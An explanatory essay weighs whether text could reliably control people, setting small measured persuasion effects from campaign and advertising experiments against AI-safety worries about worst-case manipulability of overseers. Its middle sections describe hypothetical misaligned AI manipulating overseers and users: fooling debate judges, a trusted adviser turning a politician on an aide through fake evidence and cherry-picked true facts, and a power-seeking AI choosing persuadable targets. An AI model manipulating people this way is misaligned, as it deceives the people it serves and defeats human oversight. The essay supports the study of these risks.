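# Can text reliably control people? Small average persuasion effects and the unmeasured worst case

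## What is being claimed, and how persuasion is measured

Persuasion is the deliberate use of communication to influence a person's beliefs or behaviour. Advertisers, political campaigns, charities and fraudsters practise it, and economists and political scientists have been measuring its effects for about a century. AI researchers now study it too, because language models can write messages and hold conversations, and some of these researchers are far more alarmed by what text could do.

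Research on election campaigns and work on AI safety seem to conflict on how easily people can be persuaded. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) analysed 49 field experiments (randomized experiments in people's ordinary surroundings) on American election campaigns. Their best estimate of the effect of mail, phone calls and canvassing on people's choice of candidate in a general election is zero. Their best guess from the earlier studies was that contact wins over about one voter in 800. Yet *AI safety via debate* (2018), which proposes having people judge arguments between AI systems, acknowledges that a strong AI with bad aims might "convince a human to do dangerous things via a text channel" and includes precautions against that.

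Both could be right, because they concern different quantities. Much of the confusion comes from treating at least three claims about persuasive AI as one.

### Three claims of rising strength

The mildest claim is that AI persuades better on average than people do. If human messages persuade 2 people in 100 and AI messages persuade 4, the claim is true, even though the AI messages fail to persuade the other 96. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence for this claim from experiments in which AI models outperformed political consultants and human persuaders working for an incentive.

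A stronger claim is that AI could get most people to do something they would otherwise refuse to do, such as hand over a password. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the company's scheme for grading dangerous capabilities, set its top threshold for persuasion near this point. A "Medium" model is as persuasive as typical human writing, such as an op-ed in a reputable newspaper. A "High" model is as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", and a "Critical" model could persuade "almost anyone" to act against their own interest. OpenAI called its thresholds speculative. It later moved persuasion out of the framework and into its usage rules and misuse investigations (*Updating our Preparedness Framework*).

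The most extreme claim is that AI could have near-total control, making almost any chosen person believe or do almost anything. In this case, an adversary picks the person and the goal in advance and can then write whatever works on that person. Neither of the weaker claims implies this. An AI that could persuade 70% of people to reveal a password might still fail with one particular security guard, or might get the password from the guard but be unable to make the guard do anything else. "Superhuman persuasion" can mean either that AI beats the best human persuaders on average or that it has something close to control (OpenAI used "superhuman" for its "Critical" level).

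### Why near-total control matters for overseeing AI

Developers often train AI systems on human judgment. People rate or compare a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards whatever earns their approval. An overseer is a person whose judgment developers use in this way, or to check or approve an AI system's work. Both uses work only while the overseer's approval matches the quality of the work. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of an AI that maximizes the satisfaction users report, and might keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

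Training of this kind can amount to an adversarial search, even if nobody intends it. Such a search tries many inputs against a target, keeps what works and improves on it. If near-total control is possible, then for almost any overseer there is some text that would win approval for a wrong answer. Once a search finds such text, the overseer's approval is no longer evidence that the answer is right. Oversight could also fail well short of total control, since one mistaken approval at a critical moment may be enough.

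Christiano and colleagues' proposal, iterated amplification, shows how much can depend on one person's judgment. The method addresses questions too hard for any human to answer or check directly. A human expert, H, breaks such a question into subquestions. Several copies of an AI model, X, answer those, and H combines the results into an answer to the original question. The developers then train X to give the same answers as this team of H and the copies. At the start, X answers at random and H does all the work, but each round of training makes X a little better, which makes the next team better. To save H's time, a second model learns to imitate how H chooses subquestions and combines answers, and that imitation generates the training data. If all goes well, the final X approximates an exponentially large team of copies of H. The paper's experiments used five toy algorithmic tasks and a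 hand-written program in place of H, so they did not test how well a person would perform the role.

If certain text makes H approve nonsense, a faithful imitation of H will approve it too, unless splitting the question into pieces happens to stop the text from working. *AI safety via debate* describes a method with a similar weakness, because two AI systems argue in front of a human judge and training rewards the one that convinces the judge. The paper proposes keeping each statement short, on the view that a single short sentence is unlikely to be enough to control a judge. It also proposes letting the opposing system win by pointing out the attempt to control the judge.

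Researchers still treat the problem as open. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports on debate training in which a weaker AI model judges a stronger one, and predicts that the debaters will end up exploiting the judge unless the designers restrict them. The paper acknowledges that an AI judge is an imperfect stand-in for a person. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) examines whether deliberate rhetorical strategies give one side an advantage on questions with known answers.

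### Persuasion, manipulation, coercion and deception

In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) note that some writers stretch "persuasion" to include force and threats, while others reserve it for appeals to reason. Their own definition falls between these and includes both rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts and sound reasons, and manipulation, which bypasses or undermines the person's reasoning. In practice the two mix, as in their example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames the client's body.

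Manipulation is the hardest of the terms to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most theories of it into three rough families, which treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. If manipulation had to bypass reason completely, the definition would cover very little beyond the popular idea of hypnosis. If it had to be hidden, the definition would leave out guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure, which are hard for the victim to miss. It therefore helps to include "undermining" reason alongside "bypassing" it. The entry also distinguishes these everyday tactics from "global manipulation", which reprograms all or most of a person's mental states and which philosophers usually imagine happening through brain engineering or brainwashing. Near-total control by text would come close to global manipulation, but by much more ordinary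 means.

Coercion changes a person's options rather than their reasoning, using threats or penalties to make refusing too damaging. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) defines it in roughly this way for dealings among AI agents. Deception means deliberately causing someone to believe something false. El-Sayed and colleagues count it as a special case of manipulation, though *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) cites philosophers who think manipulation is a special case of deception. This disagreement doesn't affect the evidence on how far people can be influenced.

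Whether persuasion includes coercion matters more in practice. *Persuasion* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2009), a survey of field evidence on consumers, voters, donors and investors, leaves out cases where someone uses payment or coercion. An adversary communicating by text has no reason to avoid threats or bribes. Experiments also tend to record how much people were swayed but not how. Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome "persuasive efficacy" rather than manipulative efficacy because honest arguments may have contributed to it.

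### What an experiment measures

People also change their minds for reasons unrelated to a message, so comparing their views before and after it proves little. Experimenters instead randomly assign each person to a treatment group, which is meant to get the message, or a control group, which is not. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in every other respect, so a later difference larger than chance would plausibly produce comes from the message. The average effect is the difference between the mean outcome for everyone assigned to receive the message and that for the control group.

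Nobody can observe the individual effects that go into this average. EGAP's *10 Types of Treatment Effect You Should Know About*, a methods guide for social scientists, explains that the effect on one person is the difference between what she does after the message and what she would have done without it, and that only one of the two ever happens.

The measured effect also depends on the control group. Akbulut and colleagues ran survey experiments, in which researchers pay recruited participants to read a message or hold a conversation and then answer questions. Their 10,101 participants either chatted with an AI that argued for one side or read static information cards that also leaned to one side. The reported effect is therefore the difference between having the conversation and reading the slanted cards. It might have been larger if the control group had received no information.

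For yes-or-no outcomes, researchers report effects in percentage points (pp), the unit for a difference between two percentages. A rise in support from 40% to 42% is 2 pp, or a 5% increase in the number of supporters, and advertisers may prefer to quote the bigger figure. For answers on a scale, researchers often divide the effect by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how spread out people's answers are. If answers on a 0–100 scale have an SD of 25, a message that raises the mean by 5 points has an effect of 0.2 SD. If the answers follow a bell curve, that effect moves a person from the middle of the control group to about its 58th percentile. SD effects let researchers compare studies that used different scales, but they depend on how much answers vary within the sample. Among people who mostly agree with one another, with an SD of 10, the same 5-point shift is 0.5 SD.

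In persuasion experiments, many people assigned to get a message never see it, because they are out when the canvasser knocks or throw the leaflet away unread. The average effect of assignment includes these people, so it understates the message's effect on those who saw it. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect* gives an example in which 80 of 100 people assigned to a treatment take it. The mean outcome is 50 in the treatment group and 10 in the control group, so the effect of assignment is 40. If assignment made no difference to the 20 who did not take the treatment, the whole effect comes from the other 80, and the average effect on them is 40 / 0.8 = 50.

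Kalla and Broockman already applied this correction where they could, by using estimates for the people campaigns reached, so their near-zero figure is not just a result of unanswered doors.

### The persuasion rate

An average effect can also look small because most people already agreed. A message cannot win over someone who was already on its side. The persuasion rate adjusts for this: it is the share of people reached, and not already in agreement, whom a message brings over. DellaVigna and Gentzkow give a formula that amounts to

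f = 100 × (T − C) / [E × (1 − B)]

where T and C are the shares of the treatment and control groups who do what the message asks, E is the difference between the groups in the share who received it, and B is the share who would have done it with no message. Researchers seldom observe B directly and usually put C in its place.

Suppose a message reaches everyone in the treatment group and nobody in the control group, and 42% of the treatment group support a proposal, compared with 40% of the control group. The average effect is 2 percentage points. Out of every 100 people, 60 would not support the proposal without the message, and the message convinced two of them, so the persuasion rate is 2/60, or 3.3%.

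The two measures can differ by much more than that. DellaVigna and Gentzkow imagine mailers that raise turnout by 1 pp, where only 10% of the treatment group received one and 80% of people would have voted anyway. The persuasion rate is then 0.01 / (0.1 × 0.2), or 50%. In a 1998 experiment in New Haven, door-to-door canvassing raised turnout from 44.8% to 47.2%, but canvassers reached only 27% of the households on their list. DellaVigna and Gentzkow put the persuasion rate at 15.6%. The adjustment makes much less difference for choice of candidate in a general election. If about half the voters already back the candidate, an effect of one voter in 800 becomes a persuasion rate of one in 400.

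Jun and Lee (2024), in *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-in-Differences*, show that the formula gives the true rate only if there is no backlash, meaning that the message drives nobody away. With backlash, it gives a lower bound. Suppose that, among the same hundred people, the message wins over 12 of the 60 opponents but repels 10 of the 40 supporters. Support still ends at 42%, and the formula still gives 3.3%, but the true rate is 12/60, or 20%.

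The calculated rate can instead be too high when a message reaches only some people, because the correction for exposure assumes that those people resemble the rest. If they were less supportive than average to begin with, more of them were left to convince than the formula assumes. The journal article *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* concludes that the measure, as commonly used, often overstates the causal rate.

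Jun and Lee's term "never-persuadable" can mislead, because it means only that the message tested did not move a person. In the 40%-to-42% example without backlash, the term covers 58 of every 100 people. Nobody tried a second message on them, let alone the thousandth version of one written for a single reader.

An average effect is the change a particular message produces, averaged over everyone assigned to receive it. Worst-case manipulability is how much an adversary could change a particular person using the most effective input they could find for that person. A small average effect does not put an upper limit on worst-case manipulability.

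## Theoretical arguments for and against reliable control by text

Small average effects neither rule out near-total control by text nor make it likely. People who take the possibility seriously mostly reason by analogy with computer systems, while skeptics mostly argue from evolution and from the poor record of those who have tried it.

### Bad inputs to human judgment

Paul Christiano, the first author of the iterated amplification proposal, expects human judgment to have many vulnerabilities, as complicated software usually does. Some inputs would make a person judge surprisingly badly, perhaps because of trickery, threats, a bug in the interface that collects the person's answers, or something stranger. Such inputs may be very rare, but training that optimizes hard for human approval will tend to find them, and a model that imitates the person will tend to inherit the weakness.

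Christiano measures security by how hard it is to find an input on which the system behaves badly. Counting how common such inputs are would be simpler, but it can mislead because a rare input may be easy to find. Suppose one ten-word sentence would make an overseer approve anything. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^40 ten-word sequences, so nobody would find the sentence by chance, but an adversary who knew what the overseer feared might find it in an afternoon. If finding a bad input takes an exponentially long search, in practice nobody will find one. The difficulty also depends on who is searching, so a person who is secure against every living con artist could still be vulnerable to a machine.

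Christiano's argument assumes that people are relatively secure, in the sense that other humans cannot reliably exploit them. He proposes starting with a human overseer and building, in rounds, systems that are harder and harder to exploit, which he calls security amplification. If each round doubled the difficulty of an attack, ten rounds would multiply it by about 1,000. But if the human failed on a significant share of random inputs, the process would have no secure starting point.

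In his method, no single copy of the overseer sees the whole input. Each copy handles a small piece, and the copies decide for themselves how to combine the pieces. He works through some hypothetical vulnerabilities to see whether this would help.

One example is a magic phrase. Suppose an overseer's judgment collapses on reading, or even thinking of, the words "not playing solitaire". If one copy of the overseer sees only "playing", another sees only "solitaire", and the rest work with references to what those copies know, the group might understand the sentence without any copy seeing the whole phrase. An attacker would then have to get the copies to produce the phrase themselves, and the copies could make that harder by varying their wording at random. The defence fails if the phrase is a common one, such as "one more".

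An unreasonably compelling argument convinces people when it shouldn't. In the extreme case, such arguments could make someone adopt almost any position, which would amount to near-total control. Splitting up the words does not help, because somebody eventually has to judge the argument. The overseers could instead check it in steps, asking only whether a given conclusion follows from given premises. They could then review the record of those steps and ask whether it should have convinced them. But a bad argument might survive this review, a review of the review, and every further round. Christiano finds it very hard to construct a plausible example, and he isn't sure that an argument with this property would deserve to be called unreasonable.

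His last example is a broken intuition, a gut reaction that nobody can break down into smaller steps. A thought experiment about simulations and torture might make someone panic and answer irrationally. Overseers could ask the question in many different forms, look for reasons to distrust the reaction, and treat it as only one piece of evidence. These checks would help if a particular wording caused the problem, but they would help less if the intuition were wrong however the question was worded.

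Christiano later concluded that this way of splitting up inputs could not work on its own, though he still thought the general approach plausible. He also did not propose it as a way to protect overseers from the AI they are training.

These arguments make it plausible that some inputs cause people to judge badly. They support near-total control less strongly, because an input that makes someone judge badly may not make them do what the attacker wants. A person who panics, for example, may just stop reading. The gap between bad judgment and what the attacker wants is smaller for an overseer, because turning a "no" into a "yes" takes much less precision than implanting a chosen belief.

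### Humans as systems with safety problems

In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018), Wei Dai compared people with machine learning systems. Those systems often fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to cause mistakes. They also fail under distributional shift, when conditions differ from those in training. Dai saw no reason to think that human values lack similar weaknesses, and added that even a well-meaning AI could trigger them, for instance by giving people so much power so quickly that their moral development could not keep up.

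In later discussion, Dai went further and suggested that people may behave sensibly only in a small region of possible situations and badly in much of the space around it. If so, inputs that cause bad behaviour would be much easier to find than the comparison with occasional software bugs implies.

Another researcher objected that people can reason explicitly and notice when something is wrong. People have also used explicit reasoning successfully in a world very unlike the one they evolved in, whereas current machine learning models fail on inputs very close to their training data. Dai accepted that intuition and reasoning can check each other, and that this often stops humans from exploiting one another. But both can err in the same direction, and some arguments may be extremely persuasive but wrong. Dai doubted that the safeguard would work against a stronger optimizer.

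An adversarial search is also harder to run in practice on a person than on an image classifier, because people remember failed attempts and get suspicious. An attacker can try thousands of inputs on a copy of the classifier, which keeps no memory of the failures.

### The evolutionary argument

If simple tricks with language could control people, somebody would have discovered them long ago, and the victims would have left fewer descendants. Evolution should therefore have made people resistant to such tricks. Hugo Mercier, a French cognitive scientist, built a theory of human communication on this kind of reasoning in his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020).

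In an interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Mercier began with an argument that Richard Dawkins and a colleague made in the 1970s and 1980s. Signalling lasts only if both senders and receivers benefit from it on average. Senders would evolve to stop if it harmed them, and receivers would evolve to ignore signals if most were harmful, much as cave animals lose their sight. Humans rely on communication for nearly everything, so listening must have benefited them, and it could only have done so if they were good at rejecting harmful messages.

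In his Reason article *People Are Less Gullible Than You Think*, Mercier argues that humans became more open to communication and more vigilant about it at the same time, rather than starting out gullible and learning suspicion in an arms race with deceivers. He compares communication to diet. Koalas eat only eucalyptus leaves, while rats and humans will try almost anything that looks edible, so they have to be much warier about what they eat. Other apes are more like the koala because they respond to a narrow set of signals. Chimpanzees, for example, generally don't understand pointing.

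The two accounts imply different effects when manipulation bypasses reason by exhausting or distracting a person. On the arms-race account, this disables the person's newest defences and leaves them gullible. If Mercier is right, the person reverts to an older, more conservative way of judging messages and becomes stubborn.

Experiments by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues seem to favour the arms race. Participants read statements about words in the Hopi language, such as "a ghoren is a jug", and learned a second later whether each was true. Sometimes a tone sounded at that moment and they had to press a button. The interruption made them more likely to remember a statement as true, whether it had been labelled true or false. Gilbert concluded that people initially accept whatever they read. Mercier replies that participants knew nothing about ghorens and had no use for learning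 what a ghoren is not. When people have relevant knowledge, as with "soft soap is edible", their first reaction is to reject the statement.

Mercier calls the evolved checks "open vigilance", building on a proposal in *Epistemic Vigilance*, which he co-wrote with Sperber, Clément and others. Some checks concern the message, such as whether it fits the person's existing beliefs and whether the arguments for it are good. Others concern the speaker's knowledge, motives and accountability. By default, people reject a message that clashes with their beliefs, but they will change their minds if the source has earned their trust or offers good arguments. Mercier's *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?* (2021) concludes that these mechanisms make people "largely immune to mass persuasion".

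Attempts to get round the checks have mostly failed. According to Mercier, the early experiments on subliminal advertising were fabricated, and real ones have since found no meaningful influence on behaviour. In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), Beth Barnes cites MKUltra, the CIA's Cold War research programme on mind control, as another failure.

### What the evolutionary argument leaves open

Natural selection can only act on weaknesses that somebody exploits. If a weakness takes a million trial messages to find, none of our ancestors suffered from it, and it could have persisted indefinitely. People are also imperfectly vigilant against ordinary deception, and even Mercier once gave €20 to a stranger posing as a doctor. Selection should stop short of perfect vigilance because a person who trusted nobody would lose the benefits of communication.

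Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Mercier for 80,000 Hours, raised the related objection that modern persuasion might overcome human vigilance, just as nacho-cheese Doritos overcame food instincts that had worked well until then. Mercier agreed that the environment has changed but thought the damage was modest. He guessed that even overweight people miss their calorie target by only about 10%. He thinks the main problem with information is that people reject things they should accept, such as the case for vaccines. This is a reasonable answer about the average case, but it has less bearing on the worst case, because text, unlike a snack, can be designed for one person and revised after each reply.

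The same goes for his evidence from propaganda and advertising. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* of *Not Born Yesterday* points out that humans did not evolve amid frequent messages from competing strangers. Mass media's failure to persuade is therefore weak evidence of how well people evolved to deceive each other, though it suggests that people don't believe everything they are told.

Mercier also expects little from persuasive AI because people's attention is limited. There are already far more articles than anyone will read, and he thinks few people would read even a book more persuasive than any human could write. (He acknowledged that he doesn't know much about language models.) He may be right about propaganda, but limited attention doesn't protect an overseer, whose job is to read the AI's output.

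The failed programmes are evidence against a general technique that works on almost anyone, and weaker evidence against an attack tailored to one person. The strength of this evidence depends on how well the researchers searched, and Barnes had the impression that MKUltra was not an especially careful or effective programme.

Both sides can accept Christiano's premise that humans are relatively secure against other humans, since the evolutionary argument supports roughly the same claim. But that premise doesn't establish how quickly people become easier to exploit as the attacker improves. If a persuader only somewhat better than the best humans could find exploits that no human can, past selection offers little reassurance. If even a vastly better persuader would need an impractically long search, near-total control by text may never happen. Neither evolutionary theory nor the analogy with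 software shows which of these possibilities is closer to the truth.

### Barnes's criterion and forecast

Barnes, drawing heavily on ideas from the researcher Carl Shulman, tried to make the question concrete with an imagined test of "highly competent persuasion". A person from an industrialised society is told that they will talk to an AI with a simulated face, that it can produce fake but realistic images and video, and that it may lie or try to manipulate them. They then talk to it for as long as they like. The AI meets the criterion if there is about a 50% chance that the person comes away trusting it more than other sources of information, and would keep choosing it over those sources for the next few days.

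The warning makes this test harder to pass and the short duration makes it easier, but Barnes argues that a few days may be enough, because the person only has to come back before the effect wears off. An AI could meet the criterion by winning over half the population while having no effect on the other half. The criterion is therefore closer to the claim that AI could sway most people than to near-total control of a chosen person. It also measures trust in a source, which may not extend to believing something absurd.

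Barnes gave a 15% chance that about $100 million of dedicated effort could produce such an AI at least a year before AI systems could plan strategically over long periods. Barnes gave 30% each to two weaker possibilities. One was a companion that, after some months, influences a person's opinions about as much as a charismatic and opinionated partner would. The other was an assistant so useful that the person relies on it for advice and lets it filter their news. Barnes called all of these "very made-up numbers".

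One argument for taking the possibility seriously was that persuasion suits machine learning. At $20 an hour, $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute conversations, each ending with a question about what the participant now believes. Barnes also noted that brain damage and drugs can make people hold bizarre beliefs with complete conviction. Inducing one specific belief on purpose looks much harder, although a belief about whom to trust might be easier than most.

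On the other side, Barnes cited the evolutionary argument and the small effects of political canvassing. The training signal is also poor, because what people say right after a conversation may not match what they believe a month later or how they act.

The forecast is now dated. Barnes wrote it when OpenAI's GPT-3 was a leading language model, and expected the underlying conversational technology to take another five to ten years to mature. Clark (2026) has since reported in *Import AI 462* on a study in which AI systems were more persuasive on average than expert humans in text conversations, though the study did not include Barnes's test.

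### Control without irresistible text

Some more recent arguments do not depend on an irresistible message. Cody Rushing's *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* (2026) suggests that people should picture a persuasive AI as a trusted adviser whose advice is nearly always good, rather than as a salesman. Rushing considers AI systems that outperform humans at every job that can be done remotely, and imagines one trying to convince a politician that a loyal aide is secretly undermining them.

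The AI raises the concern in its usual helpful tone. A think-tank report, which the AI helped produce, shows that the aide's past advice was poor. When the politician asks for the other side, the AI supplies the weakest counterarguments it can find. The last time the politician ignored its warnings, the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. No single message in this story is hard to resist, and the politician has no more reason to suspect this claim than the many surprising ones that turned out to be true.

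Some of the evidence in Rushing's story is fake, but an adviser could greatly shift someone's beliefs using only true statements. Suppose that 20 facts bear on the aide's loyalty, ten on each side, and that each one either doubles or halves the odds of disloyalty. Seeing all 20 would leave a person's odds unchanged. If they started at even odds and the AI showed them only five of the incriminating facts, they would end up at 32 to 1 that the aide was disloyal, assuming they took the five to be a fair sample. Checking each fact would not help, since every one is true.

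This also fits with Mercier's theory. He holds that changing people's minds takes long-established trust, demonstrated expertise and sound arguments. A very useful AI would have the first two and could easily appear to have the third. People's vigilance about sources would then make them more likely to believe the AI. Experiments on people who rely repeatedly on AI advice can test parts of this.

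Rushing predicts that such an AI could get most people to do something "slightly crazy", such as turning on a trusted aide. Rushing does not claim that it could make them believe far crazier things, such as that 1 + 1 = 3, and doubts that an AI would need that much power over people to reach its goals. The argument assumes that the AI is actively trying to mislead and that nobody has taken precautions. Rival AI systems might expose the lie, for example, though Rushing thinks they might collude instead, or might never be in a position to notice it.

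A critic of the post replied that human technical advisers also have biases and agendas, and that democracies have survived them. The critic thought the real problem was the temptation to defer to a more competent adviser, and that "persuasion" was the wrong word for it. Rushing answered that a human adviser rarely advises many decision-makers at once, and that the people they advise have done most of the important thinking themselves. The choice of word matters little for oversight, because an overseer who sees a project only through the AI's summaries can't judge its quality well, so their approval is poor evidence of it.

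*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* (2026) argues that an AI seeking power could choose whom to influence. It could back a range of ambitious people, give up on those who get nowhere and put more effort into those who make progress. Dictators have taken over countries with only human powers of persuasion, so a modest advantage over them might be enough.

An adversary who can choose among many targets is much more likely to succeed. If an approach works on 5% of people, it will usually fail on one particular person, but an adversary who can try it on 100 people, with independent results, has a better than 99% chance of succeeding with at least one. A related argument is that no salesman or cult leader persuades everyone, but perhaps most people are susceptible to some persuader. If so, an AI able to imitate all of those persuaders might succeed with most people.

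The results would probably not be independent, though. A friend of the post's author argued that societies, unlike software, notice new exploits and push back. The 95 people who turned the AI down could warn the rest. The author replies that revolutions succeed anyway, and that an AI could fail for years while waiting for a crisis, as Lenin did. But the historical examples are all people who succeeded. As the author concedes, many others with similar ambitions failed, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from persuasive skill.

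Being able to choose whom to persuade would help an AI seeking political power more than it would help an AI trying to get a wrong answer past a particular overseer. If the developer assigns the overseer, the AI can't choose its target. But if hundreds of overseers check a model's work, some of that work will reach the most persuadable of them.

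## Field experiments on political campaigns and advertising

Political campaigns and advertisers have money, professional writers and a strong interest in changing minds, so their results are good evidence of what ordinary persuasion achieves, though mostly of its average effect.

### Campaign contact before general elections

Kalla and Broockman began with 40 existing studies of American campaigns. Most randomly assigned which voters received a mailing, call, visit or advertisement, and the rest had another credible comparison group. Contact in the last two months before a general election increased the share of voters supporting the campaign's candidate by an average of 0.13 percentage points (pp). The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects compatible with the data, ran from −0.29 to 0.55 pp, so the upper end is about one voter in 175.

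The evidence on personal contact was much thinner. Eight studies of canvassing and phone calls found an average effect of −2 percentage points, but this estimate was too imprecise to rule out a useful positive effect. Research on turnout also suggested that face-to-face conversations work better than other forms of contact. Kalla and Broockman therefore ran nine new studies in 2015 and 2016 with Working America, a canvassing organisation affiliated with the AFL-CIO, the American union federation.

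Seven of the nine were randomized experiments. Working America first recruited voters by mail to take online surveys on dozens of topics, which made it harder for them to connect the surveys with a later visit. Canvassers then visited them with either a political or a placebo message. Those delivering the political message asked voters which issue mattered most to them and whom they supported, then described the candidates' records on that issue. In both groups, follow-up surveys went only to people who had answered the door, so unanswered doors did not dilute the result.

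The experiments that measured vote choice in the last two months of the 2016 campaign had a pooled effect of −0.005 SD, or about a quarter of a percentage point opposite to the intended direction, give or take 2 points. Across all the late studies of personal contact, old and new, the average effect was 0.58 percentage points, with an interval from −0.50 to 1.66. An effect at the top of that range would matter to a campaign in a close race, but it is still far from large.

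Poor canvassing does not explain the result, because the same organisation raised support for its candidate by about 11 percentage points in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic mayoral primary and raised turnout in North Carolina by nearly 2 percentage points in 2016. Fatigue from other canvassers' visits does not explain it either, since the vast majority of the voters had received no other persuasive visit.

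### Early effects that fade

Kalla and Broockman found two circumstances in which general-election campaigns did seem to persuade people. One was when campaigns contacted voters long before election day and researchers surveyed them soon afterwards. In four studies, researchers surveyed voters again later, and in three of those they also measured the effect of the same approach close to the election.

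| Campaign | Early contact, surveyed soon after | Early contact, surveyed later | Late contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailers, state legislative races | 3.0 pp | −0.7 pp | 1.6 pp |
| Television, Texas governor's race | 5.4 pp | −0.2 pp | 1.2 pp |
| Canvassing, Ohio Senate race | 5.9 pp | −0.2 pp | −0.8 pp |
| Canvassing, Washington state legislative race | 5.8 pp | 1.9 pp | not measured |

Only the effects in the first column are statistically distinguishable from zero. The television effect was gone within a week. The later estimates are too imprecise to rule out small lasting effects, but the pattern is consistent and suggests that real persuasion measured in an experiment can no longer matter by the time people vote.

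### Unusual candidates and carefully chosen voters

In the other circumstance, a candidate held an unusually unpopular position and a campaign spent heavily on finding voters it could persuade. Before Oregon's 2008 Senate election, a group that supported abortion rights surveyed voters and sent mail only to those who agreed with it. Many of them did not realise that the incumbent senator was less supportive of abortion rights than they were. The mailer corrected that belief and moved vote choice by 3.9 percentage points. Most campaigns could not do the same, because most voters do not answer surveys.

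In North Carolina, canvassers left flyers attacking the governor over a law that restricted which bathrooms transgender people could use. Black voters seemed to respond favourably and white voters unfavourably, so the organisation dropped many white voters from its list. In Ohio, the organisation also used an early experiment to decide whom to visit, and the later canvassing appeared to move the presidential vote by 2.75 percentage points. In a summary for practitioners, *What Election Campaigns Need to Learn to Persuade Voters About Candidates and Ballot Measures*, Kalla and Broockman estimate that such targeting added 5.6 votes per 100 conversations in one state's presidential race.

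They caution that all of these exceptions could be flukes, and the Ohio estimate comes from one of the two studies without random assignment. But if the North Carolina result is real, it shows how opposite reactions to the same message can produce an average effect near zero.

### Does a small average hide large effects?

Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) looked for hidden variation of this kind in *The small effects of political advertising are small*, using 59 survey experiments rather than field experiments. In each of 29 weeks between March and November 2016, they randomly assigned a fresh sample of 1,000 or 2,000 Americans to watch either one, or sometimes two, current presidential campaign advertisements or a placebo advertisement for car insurance. Participants then rated the candidates and said how they would vote. About 34,000 people took part, and the researchers tested 49 campaign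 advertisements.

On average, an advertisement moved a candidate's favourability by 0.049 points on a five-point scale and vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, though the effect on vote choice was not statistically distinguishable from zero. After the researchers adjusted for chance variation, the standard deviation of the effects across experiments was about 0.07 points for favourability and 2 percentage points for vote choice. If the effects follow a bell curve, nearly all the advertisements moved vote choice by between −3 and 5 percentage points.

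The researchers found little difference in effect between attack and promotional advertisements, between candidates and outside groups as sponsors, or between battleground states and the rest. Democrats, Republicans and independents also responded similarly, though Democrats reacted more to advertisements for their own side. A few weekly results looked dramatic by chance. The largest positive one was 0.43 points, according to the paper's *Errata*, which correct several of its figures without changing its conclusions. If journals had published only the striking results, theorists might have proposed explanations for chance variation.

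These findings make it unlikely that such advertisements have large effects on any broad group of voters. They don't show that every individual responds similarly, because the researchers compared the averages of large groups.

Participants also saw only one or two extra advertisements during a campaign that aired hundreds of thousands. Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023) tested much greater exposure in *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*. For eight months, an $8.9 million programme showed people in five battleground states social media advertisements against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden. It had no detectable average effect on turnout, but its main aim was to change whom people supported, which turnout doesn't measure.

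### Removing the advertisements from Facebook and Instagram

Another way to measure the effect of a whole campaign is to remove its advertisements. *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 US election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026), a study by academics and Meta staff, recruited 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. For the six weeks before the election, the team removed all political advertisements from the feeds of a randomly chosen group. Facebook users in the control group saw an average of 23 political advertisements a week. For another group of Facebook users, the team removed only the advertisements that campaigns had targeted using their own data about voters.

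Neither change had a detectable effect on political knowledge, polarization, candidate favourability, turnout, donations or vote choice. The estimates ruled out an effect on Trump's favourability of more than 0.024 standard deviations.

The result for votes is compatible with a larger effect. Seeing all the Facebook advertisements gained a party an estimated 2 net votes per 100 of its own supporters, with an interval from −0.2 to 4.2. (Moving one person from the opponent's side counts as two net votes.) Because the advertisements were cheap, even an effect too small for the experiment to detect could have made them worth buying.

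The experiment was also a weaker test of persuasion than its size suggests. Campaigns showed most of their advertisements to people who already supported them. Nearly half of the presidential advertisements asked for donations, and only about a quarter tried to persuade. The experiment is good evidence about what campaigns did on these platforms, but weaker evidence about what they could have done by trying to convert opponents.

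### Commercial advertising

Companies can measure persuasion better than campaigns can, because they can count sales instead of asking people what they think. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) reported experiments at eBay, which paid search engines to show its ads above the ordinary results. When eBay stopped buying ads for searches that included its own name, nearly all the people who would have clicked them clicked the free link to eBay instead.

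For other searches, eBay switched its advertisements off in randomly chosen parts of the United States, and total sales hardly changed. The advertisements brought in new and infrequent customers, but eBay spent most of the money advertising to regular customers who would have bought anyway, so the average return was negative. Without the experiments, eBay could easily have credited the advertisements with those purchases.

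An advertising effect too small to detect may still be profitable. Lewis and Rao, in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), analysed 25 large online advertising experiments by American retailers and brokerages. The typical confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide, so a company often could not tell a very good campaign from a failure. The intervals were wide because spending varied so much between individuals, with a standard deviation often ten times the average.

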